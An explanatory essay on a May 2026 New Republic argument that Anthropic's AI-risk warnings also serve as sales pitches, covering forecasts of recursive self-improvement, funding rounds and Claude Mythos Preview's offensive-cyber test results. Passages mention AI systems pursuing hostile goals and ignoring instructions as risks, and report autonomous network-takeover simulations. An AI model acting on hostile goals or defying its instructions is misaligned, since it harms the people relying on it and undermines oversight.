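# The New Republic's May 2026 argument that Anthropic's AI-risk warnings are also sales pitches

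## What did the article say, and what prompted it?

The New Republic, an American political magazine, published J.P. Meyboom's opinion article *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* on 14 May 2026. Meyboom argues that companies such as Anthropic gain commercially from their regular warnings that artificial intelligence could bring catastrophe. A prediction by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, prompted the article. Clark thought that by the end of 2028 an AI system would probably be able to build a better version of itself without human help.

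The short article moves quickly from a news item about Clark to fundraising, then the atomic bomb, then Voltaire. To follow it, a reader needs to know something about Anthropic, a few terms from AI research and finance, and what Clark and his colleagues had published in the ten days before.

### The company and the terms

Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. It makes the Claude models and is based in San Francisco. When the article appeared, Anthropic was about five years old and still privately owned. Dario Amodei, one of its founders, runs the company.

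Clark writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, and also heads The Anthropic Institute. The Institute launched on 11 March as a business unit of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It merged three existing research teams: one that tests the limits of the models' abilities, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. In its launch statement, Anthropic promised candid reports based on information that only the builders of such systems have, and gave Clark the title Head of Public Benefit. So the Institute's warnings come from inside the firm that sells the product. Clark acknowledged this double position in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), a newsletter issue from October, where he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI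 and a principal agent behind it, and wrote that he was trying to be clear about his own culpability.

The prediction concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. Partial versions already exist. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic's Institute, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average in 2021–2025, because AI systems wrote so much of it. But people still ran the process, and the Institute said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

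An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability that recursive self-improvement might cause. A system that is good at AI research builds a better system, which builds an even better one in less time, and so on. Clark expects that AI systems with little creativity could also improve themselves, but more slowly than systems with original ideas.

Two terms from finance matter as much to Meyboom's case. In a funding round, a private company sells newly issued shares to investors. The price they pay implies a valuation, the amount that they and the company agree the whole business is worth. The pre-money valuation leaves out the new cash and the post-money valuation includes it. In the week of Clark's prediction, The Decoder's *Anthropic approaches $1 trillion valuation as revenue grows fivefold* reported that Anthropic was planning to raise up to $50 billion at a valuation of about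 $900 billion. If that figure was pre-money and Anthropic raised the full $50 billion, the company would then be worth $950 billion, and the new investors would own a little over 5% of it for their $50 billion. The valuation depends mostly on profits that investors expect the company to make in the future, and so on what they think AI will become. A forecast about the technology can therefore affect the share price.

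### From a newsletter to a magazine

In *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter on 4 May, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He gave a 30% chance for 2027. He did not expect such a system in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate the process with a smaller, non-frontier model within a year or two. He said he had reached this view reluctantly and mainly from public information.

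Most of the essay is about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The best score on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length had risen from about 30 seconds for a 2022 model to about 12 hours. On a test closer to AI research, AI systems had to take small, freely available models and train them further. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had prepared. Clark warned that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the combined trend.

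Building on these numbers, he argued that AI research is largely tedious engineering, in which researchers make a system bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. Models were already good at much of this work, he said, so they might automate their own development without inventing anything radical. He did not expect this to happen in 2027 because, he admitted, models had not yet shown transformative creativity. If it had not happened by the end of 2028, he added, the current approach to AI probably had some fundamental deficiency. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, disagreed about how much creativity the job requires. Bradley expected models to take over the work of junior researchers, but not the taste and vision needed for a coherent long-term research agenda.

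NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Clark brought the date forward in October 2026, writing that full recursive self-improvement would more likely become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He cited mathematical results by AI that looked creative and TasteVal, a new test of how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that TasteVal did not examine whether a model can build its successor, or even choose which problem to work on.

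Only the last part of the May essay is a warning in the ordinary sense. In it, Clark discussed alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and worried that errors could accumulate over generations of systems. If a method works 99.9% of the time and each system trains the next, reliability falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. He also worried about who would get access to scarce computing power and about an economy with little need for workers. The rest of the essay is a forecast of how capable the product will become, and Meyboom's article is mostly about whether to read that forecast as an alarm or an advertisement.

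Three days later, on Thursday 7 May, the Institute published its research agenda (Anthropic, 2026). The agenda covers four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and society's resilience to them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and research and development done by AI. Each of its 35 short items contains at least one question. Some are about who adopts AI and what students should learn. Others are questions a seller might prefer to avoid, such as whether companies will have more reason to monitor their workers and whether people who rely on AI will lose the habit of critical thinking. One item raises the possibility of AI companies and governments slowing the spread of AI sector by sector, roughly as central banks restrain inflation.

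Four of the agenda's 35 items deal with AI systems that improve AI. One is about how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how the heads of AI companies, their boards and governments make decisions. Another is about where anyone could intervene to slow such an explosion, and who should have the power to do so. The agenda says that AI-driven AI research has "the potential for significant danger". It also reports early signs inside Anthropic that AI is speeding up AI development, and promises that more detail will be published. It gives no dates or probabilities.

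Axios' *Behind the Curtain* brought the newsletter's 60% forecast to the public the same Thursday, in a report based on an advance look at the agenda and an interview with Clark. The report opened with the forecast, then quoted Clark's version for a general audience, that by the end of 2028 it was more likely than not that someone could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so completely on its own. Clark also discussed cyberattacks and biological attacks, and spoke at similar length about abundance and how drug regulators could cope with a flood of new medicines.

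Meyboom cites only Axios for the news, and opens The New Republic article by calling it Anthropic's latest "red alert" about an impending intelligence explosion. That phrase overstates the agenda and fits the Axios report better. Meyboom writes that the agenda deals with "the likelihood" that AI will build new models without human involvement, but the claim about likelihood came from Clark's newsletter and interview. The article does not mention the newsletter essay, so its readers get the prediction without the percentages, the evidence or the caveats. Still, "red alert" has some justification. As the Axios reporters remarked, nobody plans a fire drill for a problem that seems decades away, and by asking in an official document how to rehearse for an intelligence explosion, Anthropic shows that it takes the possibility seriously.

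### The argument of the article

Meyboom first observes that AI companies warn about AI while raising capital "at historic levels". The main example is Amodei's essay about the dangers of AI, which he published on 26 January 2026 and which Fortune (2026) described as a 20,000-word warning. Meyboom notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days later, and that in the week of Clark's prediction the Financial Times reported that the company wanted tens of billions more. Meyboom concludes that the juxtaposition "is not coincidental".

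Two details need correcting. Meyboom puts the Financial Times report on the same day as the Axios one, but Tanna's Reuters summary dates it to Friday 8 May, a day later. The second error matters a little more. To show companies raising capital, Meyboom describes a sale in which more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees "recently" made $6.6 billion. The sale took place in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*, and it raised no new capital for OpenAI because the employees were selling shares they already owned. It does show that people at these companies can get rich from a high valuation.

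Meyboom then turns to the text of Amodei's essay and makes the article's central claim, that the essay is both a warning and "a pitch deck", the set of slides a company shows to possible investors. Meyboom argues that three of the essay's messages serve both purposes. The message that AI is the most consequential technology in history is a caution, but it is also what an investor dreams of hearing. The message that Anthropic is the responsible company is a moral claim, but it also presents a "competitive moat", business slang for an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The message that China is catching up expresses a geopolitical worry, but it also makes the next funding round feel patriotic.

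This is the cleverest part of the article, though all three messages are in Meyboom's words and the article does not quote a single sentence of the essay. Nor is the summary of its contents quite right. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 and lists five things to worry about:

- AI systems with hostile goals of their own
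- people who use AI to cause mass destruction
- people who use it to seize power
- economic disruption, including extreme concentration of wealth
- indirect effects of very rapid change

Meyboom splits Amodei's fourth category in two and treats the indirect effects as an afterthought. Meyboom also narrows the third category to authoritarian governments, though Amodei mentions a "rogue corporate actor" as well as a dictator. Quoting Amodei directly would have served the article better. He writes that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and that "a hugely better world" lies on the other side of the danger, which would appeal strongly to investors. But he also writes that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines and that his concerns could turn out to be moot, which would be unusual in a pitch to investors.

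Meyboom also argues that the measures Amodei supports are reasonable but far too modest for someone who "genuinely believes" that civilization-shaking systems may be a year or two away. Amodei has supported transparency laws, research into how models work, coordination within the industry, progressive taxation and training methods that give a model written principles. He says powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off, and he gives reasons for starting with limited rules.

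Instead of alleging hypocrisy, Meyboom calls the situation "more structurally tragic than that". Meyboom argues that even a lab whose leaders wanted to stop could not, because its employees would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse, its investors would sue, and China would carry on regardless. Each participant acts rationally, but the combined result may be catastrophic. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem. Meyboom contrasts the AI race with the Manhattan Project, the American programme whose scientists built the first atomic bombs under government control, against a defined enemy and towards a defined end. Many of those scientists later campaigned for arms control. The AI race has no defined end and, in Meyboom's view, its participants have not shown similar remorse.

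The last third of the article moves from the companies' finances to a paragraph on electricity, water and chips, which Meyboom thinks the rhetoric about AI conveniently plays down, and then to *Candide*, Voltaire's satirical novel of 1759. The novel's hero suffers war, earthquake and enslavement while his tutor, Pangloss, insists that everything happens for the best. Meyboom compares the AI executives to Pangloss and reads the novel's closing line, that we must cultivate our garden, as a call to attend to the workers, institutions and places that AI affects.

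Pangloss is an optimist, so he is a strange comparison for executives whom the headline accuses of doomsaying. The comparison works only if their real fault is believing that the risks are worth taking as long as responsible companies are in charge, which Meyboom seems to mean. Meyboom's own remedy, tending the garden, is also gentler than the ones Meyboom considers too modest, and Meyboom concedes that it will not stop the AI race.

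### Benefit, motive and credibility

An argument of this kind can contain three separate claims. The benefit claim is that warnings about AI commercially benefit the companies that issue them. The motive claim is that the companies issue the warnings to get that benefit. The credibility claim is that the warnings therefore deserve less belief. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. For example, a roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof will leak by winter will profit if the homeowner believes it. The roofer may have knocked on the door only for the profit, or because missing tiles were visible from the street, but the roof may leak in either case.

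Meyboom claims outright that the warnings benefit Anthropic. The claim appears in the headline, where the word "also" leaves room for the warning to be genuine, and in each double reading of Amodei's essay. Meyboom supports it with the order of events and the observation that the messages would appeal to investors, but does not cite an investor who was moved by a warning.

Meyboom mostly implies the claim about motive. "Not coincidental" could mean that Amodei wrote the essay to help with a funding round, that the essay impressed investors whatever he intended, or that rapid progress in AI produced both the alarm and the money. Meyboom does not say which. The remark about what someone who "genuinely believes" would propose comes closest to an accusation of bad faith. But in the next paragraph Meyboom sets hypocrisy aside and writes that everyone in the race "understands the dangers", and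 later calls the technologists' optimism sincere. It is hard to see how executives can understand the dangers and also not really believe in them. The kindest interpretation is that Meyboom thinks they believe in the dangers in some sense but are in no position to act on that belief.

Meyboom never makes the credibility claim, though the article's tone encourages it. The article calls Clark's forecast an "omen" and says "we're told" that AI is the most consequential transformation in history. Yet the argument depends on the warnings being largely true. Meyboom writes that AI is increasingly involved in building the next generation of AI, which is close to what Clark had said, and that "we are sprinting toward a cliff". If the danger had been invented only to sell AI, there would be no cliff and nothing tragic about a race that nobody can leave. The text does not support reading the headline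 to mean that the forecasts are hype.

Axios had drawn the relevant distinction a week earlier. In a passage labelled "Reality check", its reporters called the Institute's agenda "a positioning play". Anthropic had built a brand on being the responsible frontier lab, they wrote, and the Institute would extend that brand ahead of the next model. That is the benefit claim, with a fair amount of the motive claim. Clark replied in the same passage that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", but added that he wanted to get Anthropic ahead of the next big question. The reporters then rejected the credibility claim. They wrote that the positioning did not make the admission about recursive self-improvement any less real, and that it was all the more interesting that Anthropic had chosen to put it in writing. Meyboom quotes this report repeatedly and mocks Axios for its "minuscule" scoops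 about the AI industry, but leaves the passage out, so readers of The New Republic could easily suppose that the reporters had missed the commercial angle. Axios, however, did not explain why an admission should be just as believable when the company has an interest in making it.

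## How could warning about a product help to sell it?

Companies rarely volunteer that their products could kill people. Brian Phillips wrote in The Ringer in May 2026 that nobody expects the head of Ford to launch a pickup truck with speeches about how many more people will die on the roads (quoted in Naureckas, 2026). Anyone who thinks AI companies profit from their warnings therefore has to explain how. Somebody must hear the warning, draw a conclusion that favours the company and then help it, such as by buying its shares or signing a contract. Critics have proposed several ways this could happen, most of them years before Meyboom's article.

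### Danger as proof of power

In 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because general release would be too dangerous, but it later released the model. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building. Whatever OpenAI intended, people who hear that a program is too dangerous to release are likely to assume it is very good at something.

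In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) has since applied the word to AI companies. Vinsel was also criticizing people outside the companies. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls his complaint about Tristan Harris, a campaigner who said in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that the designers of social media would cause two billion people to have thoughts they had not intended. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this, but such power would appeal to advertisers. The journalist Joseph Bernstein had noticed that alarm about manipulation on Facebook helped the company sell advertising. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, with investors and future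 employees in place of advertisers. Unlike Facebook, the AI labs issue much of the alarm themselves.

Brian Merchant's *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) explained in more detail where the money would come from. It appeared the week Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers called for a pause in AI development. Merchant wrote that ordinary people who hear ChatGPT is frightening get curious and try it, while executives who hear AI is about to overturn their industry assume their competitors will adopt it and buy it to avoid being left behind. He thought the executives mattered more, because he doubted that OpenAI could earn most of its income from individual subscribers. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

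One of Merchant's examples is a working paper that OpenAI had just released, written with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. It estimated that AI could affect at least half of the tasks in about 19% of jobs. A finance director may see a chance to save money in the same estimate that an employee sees as a threat.

Investors have to draw a slightly different conclusion, about how big the technology could become. Michael Serazio, who teaches media studies at Boston College, makes this argument most bluntly in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology able to cause extinction. Some simple arithmetic makes the argument more plausible. Suppose an investor thinks that a lab has a 5% chance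 of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $100 billion. Leaving aside how long the investor has to wait, the lab is worth about $595 billion on average. If a warning persuades the investor that the chance is 10%, the figure rises to about $1.09 trillion. The possibility of catastrophe lowers the price surprisingly little, because shareholders cannot lose more than they paid, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also make their other investments worthless.

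Phillips adds that talk of enormous power can protect a disappointing product. His example is Google's AI search feature, which told people to put glue on pizza. He thinks such a fault would have been a disaster for an ordinary product, but that people who expect a revolution tend to see these failures as part of the disruption.

The main objection to this argument is that danger is usually bad for business, as the comparison with Ford suggests. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, also used that comparison in a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. To show how oddly the AI companies behave, he asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it. Under *Dear AI Companies*, Newport's summary of the essay on his blog, a reader pointed out that fossil-fuel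 companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to hide it. They would have had no reason to do so if danger were generally a good advertisement.

A warning can work as an advertisement if the harm and the usefulness come from the same ability, and if buyers see that they do. For example, a program that can find unknown flaws in a bank's software is useful to both a thief and the bank. Warning about carbon dioxide doesn't help sell petrol in this way, because warming the planet doesn't make petrol a better fuel. Clark's forecast fits the condition well, since an AI system that could build its successor could presumably do a lot of other difficult work. Amodei's worry about systems with hostile goals fits much less well, because a model that might ignore its instructions is a bad purchase, however clever it is. An investor could still take the worry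 as a sign of how clever the company expects its models to become.

The industry's paid advertising is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He mentions commercials in which AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies seem to prefer to make AI look harmless when they pay to reach the general public. This counts against Merchant's idea that fear attracts ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about executives and investors, who hear about AI in other ways.

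### Candour and a reputation for responsibility

Olson's April 2026 column added a psychological explanation. She says studies since the 1940s show that people, especially educated or sceptical ones, find an argument more persuasive if it admits its own weaknesses. Psychologists call such an argument a two-sided message. A sceptical listener who hears a company admit to a risk concludes that the company is honest and becomes more willing to believe its other claims. Olson thinks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has understood this since his twenties, when he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product.

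The effect may well be real, but AI labs' warnings are an odd example of it. In a two-sided message, the speaker concedes something that counts against the conclusion, whereas a lab that calls its model dangerously good at hacking isn't admitting any flaw in the model's quality. A closer example would be a lab telling investors that its model invents facts or that its customers aren't saving money. Altman's admission about privacy was more like this, because privacy risks gave people a reason to avoid the product.

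A warning that changes a listener's opinion may also not be enough to sell shares. Large investors in a funding round have their own money at stake and can ask to see the accounts, so they do not have to judge the company by how frank its chief executive sounds. They also care about what other investors will pay later. An investor who is unmoved by the warnings might buy because other people seem impressed, or might refuse because the price already reflects those people's excitement. Merchant, Olson and Newport cite no study that measured whether a warning about AI makes people think it more capable or pay more for it, so they are relying on plausibility on that point.

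A reputation for responsibility appeals to a narrower audience. A bank or hospital that wants to use AI could lose a lot from an accident. It hears one supplier talk constantly about what could go wrong, concludes that this supplier will be the most careful, and chooses it over a rival with a similar model. This is the "competitive moat" that The New Republic describes. A warning about AI in general gives customers a reason to choose Anthropic only if Anthropic also seems safer than its rivals.

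In 2023, Merchant attributed the same advantage to OpenAI. He wrote that its non-profit origins had given it a "halo of respectability", which led journalists and scientists to treat it as a research institution and scrutinise it less. When OpenAI stopped sharing the code behind its models, it said the technology was too powerful to risk in the wrong hands, but it continued to sell access to it. By June 2026, Newport was describing Anthropic as the company with a brand for safety. If a rival can gain the reputation of being the responsible lab within three years, the moat Meyboom describes offers rather weak protection against competitors.

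Olson noticed that the warnings had also changed since 2023. Altman used to talk about existential risk, but by 2026 the labs talked more about jobs and cyberattacks, and usually offered a remedy too. On 6 April OpenAI published 13 pages of proposals, including a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and a four-day week. A company that names a problem and offers to help solve it looks honest and useful. Newport and others think rules written to deal with the danger might also help the labs by keeping out smaller competitors, but that depends on which rules the labs propose.

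### The race with China

The argument about China depends on how governments respond. Officials hear that AI could be dangerous, conclude that it would be more dangerous in Chinese hands, and help American companies to stay ahead. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, wrote that arguments about existential risk make AI look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race. It saw the result in increasingly aggressive export controls. The New York Review of Books quotes Donald Trump reasoning this way in a conversation with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Trump called AI "very scary" and said that America had to win anyway, because otherwise China would.

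AI Now also gives a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI, partly because it feared Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed even by its own standards. Fear of a rival can evidently persuade a government to fund AI that does not yet work.

Meyboom extends this to private investors with a remark about patriotic funding rounds. That may be true of some investors, but AI Now's evidence is about governments, and an investor who wanted to help America compete could buy shares in several other companies. A government that believes the warnings may also decide to restrict the product. Newport reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, put Anthropic's newest models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access to them for a time.

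### Press and recruits

Alarming forecasts attract journalists, and publicity costs a company less than advertising. In 2023 New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggested that a cynic could explain the apocalyptic talk of Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a way to stay in the press and look like prophets. It added that both men might believe what they said.

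Such warnings do not reliably attract attention, however. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which roughly a million people saw in 48 hours. Fortune saw no change in the argument and attributed the difference to reach and the political mood.

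The attention is not always welcome, either. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post may have convinced readers that Anthropic's technology was powerful, but he also described the company as irresponsible, and its brand depends on people believing that it is responsible.

Recruitment is a more convincing benefit. Newport suggests that gloomy reports help the labs compete for engineers, many of whom come from a Silicon Valley culture where people already worry about AI. An engineer who thinks AI may decide the future of humanity would want to work where people take that seriously, and might accept a lower salary to do so. But such recruits are also the most likely to quit in public protest if they decide the company does not mean what it says.

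### The argument after May

All of these ideas predate Meyboom's article, and three of them appear in its remark about the "pitch deck". Several critics then took the argument in directions Meyboom had avoided.

Newport calls the labs' behaviour "doom trolling" and considers it equally monstrous whether or not they believe their own warnings. He argues that if they believe their products could cause a catastrophe, they should stop at once and lobby for everyone else to stop, and that otherwise they are exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He thinks they could simply sell useful tools and take responsibility for any harm, as other companies do, whereas Meyboom had described companies that could not stop even if they wanted to.

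The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a company believes the danger is real but also that stopping alone would leave the technology to someone less careful. Newport quotes Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement, in which the company says that a slowdown would be good if it were possible, but not while the "least cautious" developers carry on. He answers that you aren't entitled to do something wrong just because somebody else might do it. That is a serious moral objection, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic is insincere. By September Newport was blaming the labs' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), which sounds much more like fanaticism than marketing.

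Richard Seymour took up this third possibility in Jacobin that month. He does not doubt the sincerity of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In Seymour's view "the risk is the justification", because conscientious people tell themselves that if they do not build the technology, worse people will. This adds an audience that Meyboom had overlooked, the company's own staff. A warning can persuade them that their work is necessary before it persuades any investor.

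Seymour also argues that the warnings are not credible, a claim Meyboom did not make. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so stories about AI turning on people are confused. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his conclusion that unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from present harms such as lower wages, fraud and the water and energy that data centres consume. The thermostat is a poor example for his purpose, because a faulty one can let the pipes freeze even though it has no goals. Engineers can likewise ask what an AI system will do without settling whether it wants anything. His point about diverted attention would hold even if the threats were well founded, since politicians have limited time.

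Serazio's version in October is the easiest to defend because it leaves out Meyboom's hints about motive. He says that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising" and that they help to sell AI "intentional or not". But leaving out motive also makes the claim difficult to test. Newport found that an optimistic OpenAI paper from June, in which the company promised to make people's lives better, read like ordinary marketing. If frightening and cheerful statements about AI are both advertising, then almost anything an AI company publishes will count as a sales pitch, and calling the warnings one tells us very little about them.

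In September, *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, also published in The New Republic, stated flatly that the industry keeps telling people its technology could kill them because this "excites investors". This was a stronger claim than the May headline's, which was that the warnings were "also" sales pitches. The September article cited Meyboom for support but gave no new evidence about investors.

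### A warning with a price list: Claude Mythos Preview

Most of these warnings are too general to check. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was specific, came with a price for the model, and was about an ability outsiders could test.

Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview in March after a data leak, before Anthropic was ready to publicise it. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said that only selected organisations could use it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained the restriction by reporting that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.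 Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by the morning. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could publish few details, and its researchers admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a plan for eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to groups that help secure open-source software.

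Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, called the announcement an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" in a 2026 blog post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The access Anthropic had offered him never arrived, so someone else ran the model on his code, and it found one low-severity flaw. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that Mythos was not significantly better than earlier tools. Many people replied that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, as Stenberg himself later noted. Finding little in such clean code is weak evidence about what Mythos would find in other programs.

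The results for Firefox were very different. Its developers fixed 22 security flaws after a search with Opus 4.6, then another 271 in a single release after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary. The comparison was not controlled, since the second search may have been longer or more thorough, but a twelvefold difference is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's view that little had changed.

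The most useful evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also had the model try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. It also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three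 of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

So the warning's central factual claim was true, and Anthropic had not made up the model's ability as advertising. Whether the model was too dangerous to release is a separate judgement.

It was still a very good advertisement, because the danger gave frightened customers a reason to buy what Anthropic was selling. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's observation that in the British tests the model did better the more computing the testers paid for. This means that a company can protect itself only by spending more to find its own flaws than attackers will spend. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was soon trying to get access, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos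 Identifies 271 Vulnerabilities in Mozilla’s Firefox*, and Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. The need to outspend attackers is a stronger commercial argument than any in Meyboom's article. It also works better if the warning is accurate, because customers who search their software and find nothing will probably not keep paying.

However, Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its most capable model from nearly all of its customers for nine weeks, and it provided some of the use for free. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of this class for general use, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that safeguards prevented ordinary programmers from using it to break into computer systems. Fortune noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Newport asked why the company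 could not have added the safeguards in April and avoided the whole episode. Perhaps they were not ready. But nine weeks was a short head start for defenders, given that Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details. Quartz (2026) also reports that a small group of people got into the restricted model without permission on the day of the announcement.

The delay doesn't show whether the caution was genuine, because a company that feared misuse would have held the model back, but so might one that wanted its customers to feel they were missing something. Anthropic soon had competition. By May the British testers had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well ahead of the trend they expected, The Decoder reported. The price has also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what the first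 partners paid.

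## Did the money follow the warnings?

Meyboom's main evidence that warnings help Anthropic is that the company announced $30 billion of new funding at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay. The dates are right, but the funding negotiations had begun before the essay appeared.

### The February round

On 7 January, nineteen days before the essay, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue planned to lead a $10 billion round. The valuation was $350 billion before the new money. According to Fintech News, Anthropic had already signed a term sheet, which sets out the main terms of a deal. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) had given the same valuation about seven weeks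 earlier, on 18 November, when Nvidia and Microsoft announced investments in Anthropic.

The February deal closed at that price, since the $380 billion post-money valuation minus the $30 billion of new money is $350 billion. The whole increase was the cash investors had just put in, though The New Republic's description of the round as "bringing its valuation to $380 billion" could easily lead a reader to suppose that they thought more highly of the company after reading Amodei. His essay cannot have raised the price, because the lead investors had settled on it before the essay appeared.

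The round did grow, from $10 billion to $30 billion. At a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, that increased the stake sold from 2.8% to 7.9% of the company. So the essay might still have helped Anthropic sell more shares at the same price.

The timing makes it unlikely that the essay drew the first extra $10 billion. On 27 January, the day after the essay appeared, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had doubled its target. Anthropic expected to lock in between $10 billion and $15 billion as early as that day. Few investment committees could have read a 20,000-word essay and committed billions because of it within a day. eWeek's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round* (2026) reported one investor's estimate that demand was five to six times the original target, or $50 billion to $60 billion, far more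 than Anthropic eventually took. The previous round had also grown, from a planned $5 billion to $13 billion, according to Shibu's *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* (2025).

The last $10 billion is harder to account for. Fernholz (2026), in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round*, still gave the size as $20 billion on 9 February, three days before the deal closed at $30 billion. Anthropic (2026) said the total included part of the investments of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November, but did not say how large a part. Some of the rest may have come from people who admired the essay, but so many investors were already waiting that Anthropic didn't need new admirers to fill the round.

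A slower effect is still possible. Anthropic's leaders had been warning about AI for years, and those warnings may have helped convince investors by November 2025 that the company was worth $350 billion. The dates also don't show why Amodei published when he did. He must have known that his company was raising money, but if he hoped to influence the round, he published very late.

### A better example from the spring

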